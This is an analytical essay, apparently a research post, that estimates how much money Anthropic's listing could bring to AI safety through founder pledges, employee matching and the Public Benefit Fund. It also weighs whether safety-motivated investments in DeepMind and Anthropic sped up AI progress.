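The largest sums that Anthropic's rise could bring to AI safety belong to its founders and staff. They got their shares for working there, not as safety-motivated investors like Tallinn and Moskovitz, so their gifts would not strictly be recycled returns. But the investors of 2021 and 2022 paid for wages and computing before Anthropic had anything to sell, and without money like this the staff's shares would have been worth little. The founders alone have pledged about $112 billion to charity, valued at the listing price, though they have not reserved any of it for AI safety. Their pledges are worth five or six times as much as Tallinn's stake and the one Moskovitz gave away combined.

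### The founders' 80%

Dario Amodei set out the promise in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, and Anthropic repeated it in its filing for the listing. It covers seven people: Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has pledged 80% of their personal shares to philanthropy. Their stakes are nearly equal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists them from the filing, and they run from 232 million shares for McCandlish to 244 million for Brown. The value of the promise at the listing price is therefore:

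7 founders × 240 million shares × $83 × 80% = about $112 billion

Using the exact holdings, which total 1.69 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company, gives the same answer. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the pledge's value, which is why published figures for the pledge differ so much.

| Date and share price | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|
| May 2026 private round, $58.90 | $79 billion |
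| Listing price, $83 | $112 billion |
| First close, 19 November, $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Close on 23 November, $87.64 | $118 billion |

These sums are at most a few percent too high, because they include shares that the founders sold in the offering and stock options, which the holder must pay to turn into shares. The sums also leave out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder. He is not one of the seven in the filing, and Anthropic has not disclosed his stake.

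Nobody could enforce the pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and does not specify the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders could give to working charities, or to foundations and donor-advised funds that might hold the money for years. Few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

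There are still reasons to take the promise seriously. A founder who keeps it will have about $4 billion left at the listing price, so it requires no great sacrifice in comfort. The founders would also lose little power. A company the seven own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a founder keeps a say in how that company votes while holding just 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Founders elsewhere often keep their stock because they would lose control without it. Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their Class A shares and still control those votes, although a separate trust has the authority to choose most of the board.

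The founders have said little about which causes they will fund. In his essay, Amodei ties the pledge to inequality. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argues that people enriched by AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. Kaplan has recalled that as doctoral students he and Amodei spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. That sounds like effective altruism, which could lead them to fund malaria nets as easily as AI research. The day after the listing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. None of the seven founders seems to have promised a particular sum to outside safety groups.

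### How the employee match works

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they give to charity. With 5,300 employees, that would be some 2,600 people. For people hired by the end of 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give, on up to half of the shares in their pay package. For later hires, it adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter. Employees who pledged under the older terms appear to have kept those terms.

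Both the ratio and the limit fell, so the difference is larger than it looks. Suppose two employees were each granted 100,000 shares, counted after the September split, and each gives as much as the company will match. Suppose also that the matching shares go to the same charitable account as the gift.

| | Hired in 2022 | Hired in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
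| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| The account receives | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
| Value at $83 | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares, $4.15 million | 75,000 shares, $6.2 million |

The employee from 2022 gives away half of a grant worth $8.3 million, and charity receives twice the value of the whole grant. In practice, the gap between early and late hires would usually be even wider, because a new employee's pay buys far fewer shares at today's price than it would have in 2022.

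Anthropic contributes its part of the match in Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these shares have the same economic rights as Class A shares and normally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity that sells its matched shares therefore doesn't have to accept a lower price because they lack votes.

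The other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. According to Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the financial figures that Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing included this cost as a non-cash expense, meaning that the company paid in shares. Suppose, hypothetically, that a year's matching cost $1 billion in shares while the company was worth $1 trillion. Every stake would lose about 0.1% of its value, and a shareholder with 1% of the company, roughly Tallinn's stake, would in effect contribute $10 million to causes that its employees chose.

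### Which gifts are final, and when the rest can move

The filing shows one irrevocable gift by a founder. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, and Lichtenberg notes that he still votes them but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a little over 2% of what he has promised. It is not public which groups, if any, have received grants from those funds.

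Employees, too, have put shares into donor-advised funds. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many with any confidence.

Holders cannot donate most of the rest yet, because the lock-up bars gifts as well as sales. The early releases described above free part of the staff's holdings, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. For most holders, the restrictions last up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, and may end sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results earlier. The founders can sell or donate some shares at around the same time. Their remaining shares may stay locked for a full year, until 18 November 2027, unless the third-quarter results come first.

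The founders received almost $2 billion in cash between them from the shares they sold in the offering. If the promise covers those shares, as its wording suggests, the pledged 80% would come to nearly $1.6 billion before tax. That is more than the roughly $1 billion Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety this year, and no lock-up applies to the money. There is no public sign of where it will go.

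### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

A month before the listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from the founders' pledge and the employees' gifts. These shares were 5% of the fully diluted total at the end of June, and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. How much this could add depends on whether each 50% is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If Anthropic became worth four times the baseline, the first method would allow six additions, totaling 12% of the company, while the second would allow three, totaling 6%. Anthropic has promised to publish the milestones and details of how it will govern the fund in the coming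 months. It has not said when the fund will start to pay out.

The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a registered charity. Anthropic says it wanted the freedom to switch between kinds of giving. This structure means that Anthropic still controls the shares, whereas US law would require a registered charity to use them for charitable purposes. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, but beyond that, outsiders have to rely on its word and its duties as a public benefit corporation. Moskovitz's transfer was more binding if it was to a charity.

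Anthropic mentions large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as purposes for the fund. The only example it works out is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic lists safety research among the work it already does inside the company, because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit, and the fund is for work that does not fit there. Independent safety groups could still qualify, for example by running independent tests of Anthropic's models, which the company cannot do itself. But the announcement alone does not justify counting any part of the $70 billion as AI safety money.

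Anthropic's other recent commitments also go mostly to causes other than AI risk. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Of the $440 million total, only this last gift, about 9%, concerns AI risk, and it funds political advocacy rather than research.

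### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known estimate of what all this could amount to comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, calls it "napkin math", and it has three parts:

| Source of money | Her assumption in May 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
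| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate, scaled up for the higher valuation | $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |

She then assumes that the donors spend 10% of the total each year, which gives $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, the figure would be closer to $100 billion. She says it could also be much lower if the companies do poorly or the donors become cautious.

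Almost 60% of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no connection to Anthropic's early investors. Ransohoff's figures for Anthropic come to $150 billion, or $15 billion a year. The filing has since shown that the founders' stake is about 10%, not 13%, but the rise in the share price has more than offset the difference. Her figure of $60 billion for employees is by far the least certain. It is based on someone else's estimate that staff had $20 billion to $40 billion in donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range up to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff deliberately chose a figure near the bottom. Adjusted for the rise in the share price since May, her figure would be about $85 billion. With the founders' $112 billion, the pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees would then be worth roughly $200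 billion at the listing price, not counting the Public Benefit Fund.

The 10% assumption has drawn the most criticism. In Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Nick Allardice, who runs the antipoverty charity GiveDirectly, objects that the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4.4 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, put the usual rate at 1% to 1.5% in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, where he debated the estimate with Coefficient's Alexander Berger in July. Berger called 10% "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies.

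Part of this disagreement arises because the two figures measure different things. The 1.2% is the share of their total wealth that rich people give, including money they never meant to give away. Ransohoff's 10% is the rate of spending from money she treats as already set aside for charity. Her method is better for shares in a donor-advised fund, because the donor can't take them back and such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answers that payouts vary widely around that average, with some donors emptying their accounts within a few years and others leaving them untouched for life. The founders still own their shares and may keep them, so Allardice's base rate is a good reason for caution about how much they will give.

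Reich also gave the best reason to expect these donors to give faster. Someone who believes that AI will transform the world within ten or twenty years has little reason to save for later and, if they act on that belief, should be giving now. But they may not find enough projects to fund. Ransohoff herself thinks that $50 billion a year would be enough to run 67 organisations the size of Coefficient, and that donors who can't find enough projects they like won't spend the money.

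### How much might go to AI safety

Several things make donations to AI safety more likely. The donors work with the technology every day, and many joined a company that presented itself as more careful than its rivals. The match also multiplies early employees' gifts the most, turning a dollar in shares into four for someone hired in 2022 and into two for someone hired in 2025. This gives a lot of influence over where the money goes to people who chose Anthropic when it was small and known mainly for its concern about safety. They are probably more worried about AI than the thousands who came later, though no published survey confirms it. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety. Ransohoff, according to a column in DT Next, expects the new philanthropy to centre on the "AI transition", but that phrase covers lost jobs and medical research as well as the control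 of dangerous systems.

There is about as much evidence that other causes will receive money. Effective altruists, who are well represented among Anthropic's early staff and their friends, have long divided their money between AI, global health and animal welfare. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion, because it expected considerably more money for such work. Coefficient knows many of these donors, so its expectation is some evidence. Charities are preparing for more money too. GiveDirectly has arranged a supply of mobile phones so that it can send cash to many more poor households. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. These are hopes, though, and charities have good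 reason to express them where donors might read them.

How much of the money goes to AI safety depends a good deal on whether donors choose for themselves or hand the choice to someone else. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively and finish giving in their lifetimes without employing a large staff, which is hard to do without an organisation like Coefficient. Coefficient might divide donors' money roughly as it divides its own, with a third to a half going to AI safety. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his. When Semafor asked him how large Coefficient might become, he said "we have basically no idea", since Anthropic's donors are just a bunch of individuals.

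The donors' past grants would be the best guide to their future giving, but American donor-advised funds do not have to reveal which donor recommended which grant. Any estimate of the safety funding therefore depends on guesses about how fast the donors will give and what share will go to safety. The table uses such guesses for the $200 billion that Anthropic's founders and employees may have pledged. Its 10% safety share is close to the share of Anthropic's own recent commitments that concerned AI risk, and its 40% share is within Coefficient's range.

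| Given away each year | A tenth to AI safety | 40% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, and neither is absurd. At the low end, the pledges would add less than a quarter to what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. At the high end, they would provide about eight times what Coefficient expected to commit, and safety groups could not hire fast enough to use it well. Some groups would also hesitate to depend on Anthropic shares while evaluating Anthropic's models. The low end deserves more weight for the first year or two, because most of the shares are locked until May 2027 or later and new donors usually take time to decide.

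## Whether the investments sped up AI

The safety-motivated investments probably sped up the arrival of capable AI, though more likely by weeks or months than by years. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic is the most likely to have had this effect, because few other investors would have paid so much for a laboratory without a product in 2021. Tallinn's and Musk's holdings in DeepMind were too small to have contributed much to its progress, although what Musk learned as a shareholder may have contributed to the founding of OpenAI.

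An investment speeds up AI only if it first speeds up the company, which depends on whether the company would have found the money elsewhere. The company must then speed up the field, which depends on what its rivals would have done without it. The two effects multiply:

acceleration = time the company gains × effect on the field

The effect on the field is the number of days sooner that the most capable AI anywhere advances for each day the company gains. In an invented example, an investment lets a company reach its milestones six months sooner and the effect on the field is 0.2, so the field gains 1.2 months. If other investors would have supplied the same money only a month later, the company gains one month and the field gains six days. An investor can therefore answer the claim that an investment sped up AI by showing either that others would have supplied the money or that the company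 made little difference to the field.

### Tallinn and his critics

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", which assumes that other investors would have supplied the money without him. He defended that assumption in an online discussion in 2025, after a critic posted a long argument that Anthropic's early researchers had sped up AI in the name of safety. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. Without him and Moskovitz, he thought, Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better price, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. In his view, Amodei and the other founders went to sympathetic investors because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy.

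He had another reason for holding the shares. He gives more when he is worth more, and he thinks safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. Shares bought for this reason are like insurance against fast progress, as long as buying them doesn't cause much of it.

The critic agreed that by 2021 venture capitalists were probably interested enough to supply a few hundred million dollars, but he argued that the people who feared AI had given Anthropic more than money. They had also recommended it to engineers and vouched for its intentions, and if they had refused as a group, the company might have lost much of its support. He would have preferred them to coordinate against the creation of another company trying to build human-level AI, even if that meant giving up the profits and whatever influence they had.

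Tallinn conceded that having safety-motivated investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he was unsure. This may matter more than it seems, because a laboratory with no product depends heavily on the people it can hire. A venture capital firm could have matched Tallinn's cheque, but it had no reputation among researchers who were worried about AI.

Tallinn also conceded that his reasoning is open to an objection from functional decision theory, which holds, roughly, that people should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Any one safety-minded investor can say that the round will fill without them. But if all of them reason this way and invest, they may fill the round themselves, each displacing only other safety-minded investors.

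A comment by Wei Dai prompted the concession. Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to rest the case on that theory, because he doubts that people reason similarly enough for it to apply. He declined to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought made catastrophe more likely, and because he worried that owning shares would bias what he said about the company.

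The objection is valid even without an unusual decision theory. Several of the investors belonged to the same social circles and could have acted together, so the fair comparison is with a world in which none of them invested. Tallinn discussed the purchase at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and he hesitated because it might signal approval. He still does not find it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined.

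### Who else would have paid

For each funding round, the size of the safety-motivated share shows how much money other investors would have had to replace.

| Round | Raised | Safety-motivated share | Interest from other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010–11 | At least $2.25 million | None known | Very little |
| DeepMind, 2011–13 | Not public | Small, judging by a final stake of about 4% | Some |
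| Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million | Possibly most of it | Disputed |
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | $580 million | At least 86%, counting FTX | Probably not enough at that price |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $450 million | None among the named investors | Strong |

DeepMind's first funding round was the hardest to replace. Hardly anyone in 2010 would fund a company trying to build general intelligence, and without Founders Fund the laboratory might have started much later or not at all. But Thiel's motive was probably not safety, so any speedup from that investment shouldn't be attributed to the safety-motivated investors. When Tallinn and Musk bought their shares, DeepMind already had a backer with far more money than the company was seeking.

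Without Tallinn's and Musk's money, DeepMind, which was short of cash, would probably have hired a little more slowly or looked for a buyer a little sooner. An earlier sale could have sped up its research, because Google could supply far more computing power than DeepMind's shareholders could. The two men's investments therefore sped up DeepMind's work only slightly, and may have slowed it.

Anthropic's first round is harder to judge because sources disagree about how much difficulty its founders had raising money. Anj Midha, an early investor, introduced the founders to 22 venture capital firms and 21 declined, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Most of them asked what GPT-3 was, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, although that language model, which Amodei's team had built at OpenAI, was the best evidence of what the team could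 do. The same summary reports that the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million.

This is limited evidence against Tallinn's claim that such founders have no trouble raising money. Midha's account flatters him, since in it he saw what 21 other firms missed. Podcast Digest also credits Amazon with helping to close the round, though Amazon first invested in 2023, so its account mixes up different years. Start-ups routinely get dozens of refusals before an investor agrees, so 21 refusals show that Anthropic did not raise money easily, but not that nobody else would have invested.

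Similar companies are a better test. Index Ventures, an ordinary venture capital firm, led a $40 million round in September 2021 for Cohere, a Toronto start-up building language models. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, raised $65 million from venture capitalists in April 2022. Anthropic's founders had a stronger record than the founders of either company, so Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have existed without him. It might well have started with less money, though, since Cohere's round was a third the size of Anthropic's first and Adept's was half the size.

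Nobody at the time was offering to match FTX. The 2022 round depended on Bankman-Fried's circle even more than FTX's 86% share suggests, because Anthropic also listed as investors Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX engineer. FTX's purchase valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion, not much less than the company's valuation in early 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Spark Capital had agreed to lead a $300 million investment at that valuation, not counting the new money, and described a "fervor" among venture capitalists for companies of this kind.

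Ordinary investors in the middle of a boom paid only about 11% more than FTX had paid well before it. The sharp fall in technology shares in 2022 partly explains why the increase was so small. Even so, it is doubtful that the same firms would have invested $500 million in Anthropic at FTX's price in October 2021. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have raised less at first and waited until 2023 for the rest.

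FTX paid in October 2021 and the large outside investments came about 16 months later, so Anthropic gained at most roughly 16 months. The true figure must be lower, since Anthropic could not have spent $500 million at once and would have raised something in the meantime without FTX's money. A gain of three months to a year seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

After that, Anthropic no longer needed investors who shared its concerns about AI safety. Anthropic announced that Spark, Google, Salesforce Ventures and others had supplied $450 million in the next round, and according to Clark, Google had separately invested about $400 million. If the safety-motivated investors sped up Anthropic, they did so in its first two years.

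### DeepMind, Google and the founding of OpenAI

The argument that DeepMind sped up AI is mostly about the competitors it provoked. In late 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen alone, and Google bought the company within weeks. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The match drew a huge audience in China, and the following year the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI.

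Google's ownership of DeepMind also helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI five years later, so the reaction to Google's ownership of DeepMind helped create Google's two strongest American rivals.

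If OpenAI exists because of DeepMind, the effect on the field could be large. The critic who debated Tallinn guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google had the technology but was reluctant to use it. Its head of AI research reportedly failed to persuade executives to spend much more on language models even after GPT-3, and they treated them as urgent only when ChatGPT came out.

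But Google was investing heavily in AI before it owned DeepMind. It started its own AI group, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2013 it bought the small company that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had formed with two of his students, after an auction in which Microsoft and Baidu also bid. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013, before the DeepMind sale. In 2017, Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the design on which GPT and Claude are both based. The ingredients of today's language models would very likely have appeared without DeepMind, though the company that had them might have been less eager to release them.

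Altman's email fits either reading. He was worried about Google, which would have led the field with or without DeepMind. Musk was worried more specifically about DeepMind and the people who controlled it. Without DeepMind, OpenAI might have started later or with less money, but there is no good way to estimate how much later.

Shareholders who owned 4% of DeepMind, and whose money it barely needed, bear very little responsibility for this. Musk may be an exception. If being a shareholder deepened the fear that led him to found and fund a competitor, his $5 million may have sped up AI more through what he learned than through what DeepMind bought with it. But he might have become just as alarmed without investing.

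Moskovitz and Tuna's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 raises the same problem. OpenAI relied on donations at the time, and by 2020 it had built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The grant is probably harder to defend against the charge of speeding up AI than Moskovitz's purchase of Anthropic shares is.

### Claude before and after ChatGPT

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's researchers concerns work they did before they founded the company, which the 2021 investments in Anthropic can't have caused. Amodei's team scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish co-wrote with others a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. This gave AI laboratories a reason to build bigger models.

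The investors are responsible only for the effect of these people working at a new company. Without Anthropic, most of them would presumably have stayed at OpenAI or joined another laboratory, and some of their discoveries would have been made there at about the same time. But a second strong team adds competition, which gives both teams a reason to hurry.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. Amodei later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. "Probably the world gained a few months," Amodei said. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

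Anthropic deserves some credit for passing up an early release that it expected to be very lucrative. The decision also supports Tallinn's side of the argument. When Anthropic announced its first round, it said it expected to focus on research in the immediate term, and its investors were content with that. Ordinary venture capitalists would have been more likely to press for a product. If Anthropic had taken their money instead, the race that followed ChatGPT might have started some months earlier, with Claude.

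But Amodei's figure of a few months is relative to a world in which Anthropic built Claude and released it at once, so it doesn't show that AI came later than it would have without Anthropic. Rivals can also speed up if they hear about a model before its release. In an online discussion, one participant guessed that there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another participant ranked the options from the one that speeds up AI least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, and giving public demonstrations with a full release. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 falls somewhere in the middle of that ranking.

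Anthropic held back less as it grew. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, it argued that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it considered noticeably better than any other available model. It told someone who asked that it had no policy against releasing such a model.

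Some of Anthropic's supporters had thought it would not advance the frontier of AI. According to one second-hand account, Moskovitz, a leading safety-motivated investor, sincerely believed that the company had an explicit policy against doing so and would stay slightly behind its rivals. Employees who heard this said that holding back had perhaps been the general strategy for a time but was never a commitment.

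Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled roughly four months of progress at the usual rate. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2's score.

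On this index, if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2, a model about as capable would have come out about eight days later. That is a very small acceleration, but the estimate assumes that OpenAI would have kept to the same schedule without competition from Anthropic. A company that expects a rival's release has a strong reason to release its own model sooner, and the scores cannot show how much this sped up OpenAI.

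### Close rivals and copied practices

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its competitors are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one of these companies vanished, the others would reach its level within a few months, so any single company has a limited direct effect on the pace of AI, whoever funded it.

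The limit is less firm for Anthropic's whole history. The companies are close together partly because each spends heavily to keep up with the rest. If Anthropic had not been founded in 2021, OpenAI and Google might have raised less money, trained smaller models and released them later. The gap between rivals today can't show whether all of them would be less advanced without Anthropic.

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic changed how its rivals behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested after a few candidates mention it. Published safety research can also spread, because any competitor may use it.

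The clearest case of copying is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023, in which the company promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies over the following months. Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them, because the British government had also asked the leading companies to set out such policies before its AI safety summit that November. Critics argue that these policies are voluntary and weak, and that they gave governments an excuse to put off binding rules, which would mean the copying did harm.

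A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access and judges whether its safety practices are adequate. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to having such evaluators. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has "a real tension," since it works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by leading, Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still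 push others to improve their practices, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could have had part of the benefit without leading the field.

Others think who builds AI matters more than how soon it is built. One participant in the debate over Anthropic's researchers argued that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who don't fear it. In this view, the resulting delay would have to be very long to make up for the worse developers. Whether that is right depends largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Who builds it matters most if careful developers can make it safe within a year or two. If that takes many years, even careful developers will run out of time, so each extra month is valuable.

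Amodei has moved some way towards the second view. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still thinks halting development is neither feasible nor desirable. But he can hardly maintain that speed matters little, and Anthropic is one of the companies that set the pace.

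### The estimate of two to three days

Anthropic acted on this concern by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic is using the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security around it.

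The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has received grants from Tallinn, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the project's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the work of AI research. The forecasters work out when AI reaches certain milestones under normal conditions and how far a policy moves those dates. One milestone is AI that can fully automate AI research, and a later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The inputs are very uncertain, so the results cover a wide range, and the published number is the median.

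Postponing one training run by six weeks delays Anthropic's overall progress by only a few days because its other research continues. Its staff can still run experiments, test ideas for the next model and use current models to help them. When the run starts, it can include improvements that would not have been ready earlier.

The project has assessed stronger measures in the same way. One is a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model themselves to see how such waits would affect when superintelligence arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes another measure, a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making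 AI more capable.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

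A 14-day wait slows research far more than a six-week delay because it applies to each new model, so the lost time accumulates. But Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The cap slows research the most because it cuts the experiments themselves. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate the cap as similar to a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They expect the cap to slow research immediately and the wait to help more over the long term.

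The estimate describes a six-week delay to one training run at a company that keeps its staff, its computers and its existing models. Taking away FTX's money in 2021 would have left Anthropic with fewer of all three, so the estimate doesn't measure how much that money sped up the field. Scaling it up ignores this difference. A delay to the field of two to three days out of 42 is a ratio of about 0.06, and applying that ratio to even a full year gained from FTX's money would give only about three weeks.

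The estimate also can't be reliably scaled up to cover the company's whole life. There were about 48 six-week periods between May 2021 and November 2026, and at two to three days each they would add up to three to five months. But without Anthropic, researchers would have had no earlier Claude models to use and OpenAI would have had no Claude to compete with, so the true figure could be much larger. It could also be much smaller, because OpenAI and Google would have had more than five years to hire the people who built Claude.

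## The money gained weighed against the costs

At the listing price of $83 on 18 November 2026, Tallinn's and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares were together worth roughly $20 billion. No public record connects any profit from those shares, or from any safety-motivated investor's DeepMind shares, to a grant for AI safety. The table lists every case, with paper values at the same listing price. It includes Anthropic's founders and staff because their pledges are so large, although they earned their shares by working there.

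| Holder and company | Sum invested | Paper value | Realised value | Traced to safety work | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | Not public | None left | $4–6.5 million | None | Bought 2011–13, sold 2014 |
| Musk, DeepMind | $5 million | None left | $12–20 million | None | Sold 2014 |
| FTX, Anthropic | $500 million | None left | $1.34 billion | None | Paid October 2021, round closed April 2022, sold 2024 |
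| Tallinn, Anthropic | Under $204 million | $15.6 billion | None known | None | Bought 2021–22 |
| Moskovitz, Anthropic | Probably under $100 million | $2.9–7.4 billion | None known | None | Bought 2021, moved to a nonprofit 2025 |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research, Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Not public | None | Bought 2021–22 |
| Anthropic's founders, pledged shares | None | $112 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | None | Pledge announced January 2026, some shares sold November 2026 |
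| Anthropic's staff, pledged shares | None | Roughly $85 billion | Not public | None | Pledged over several years |

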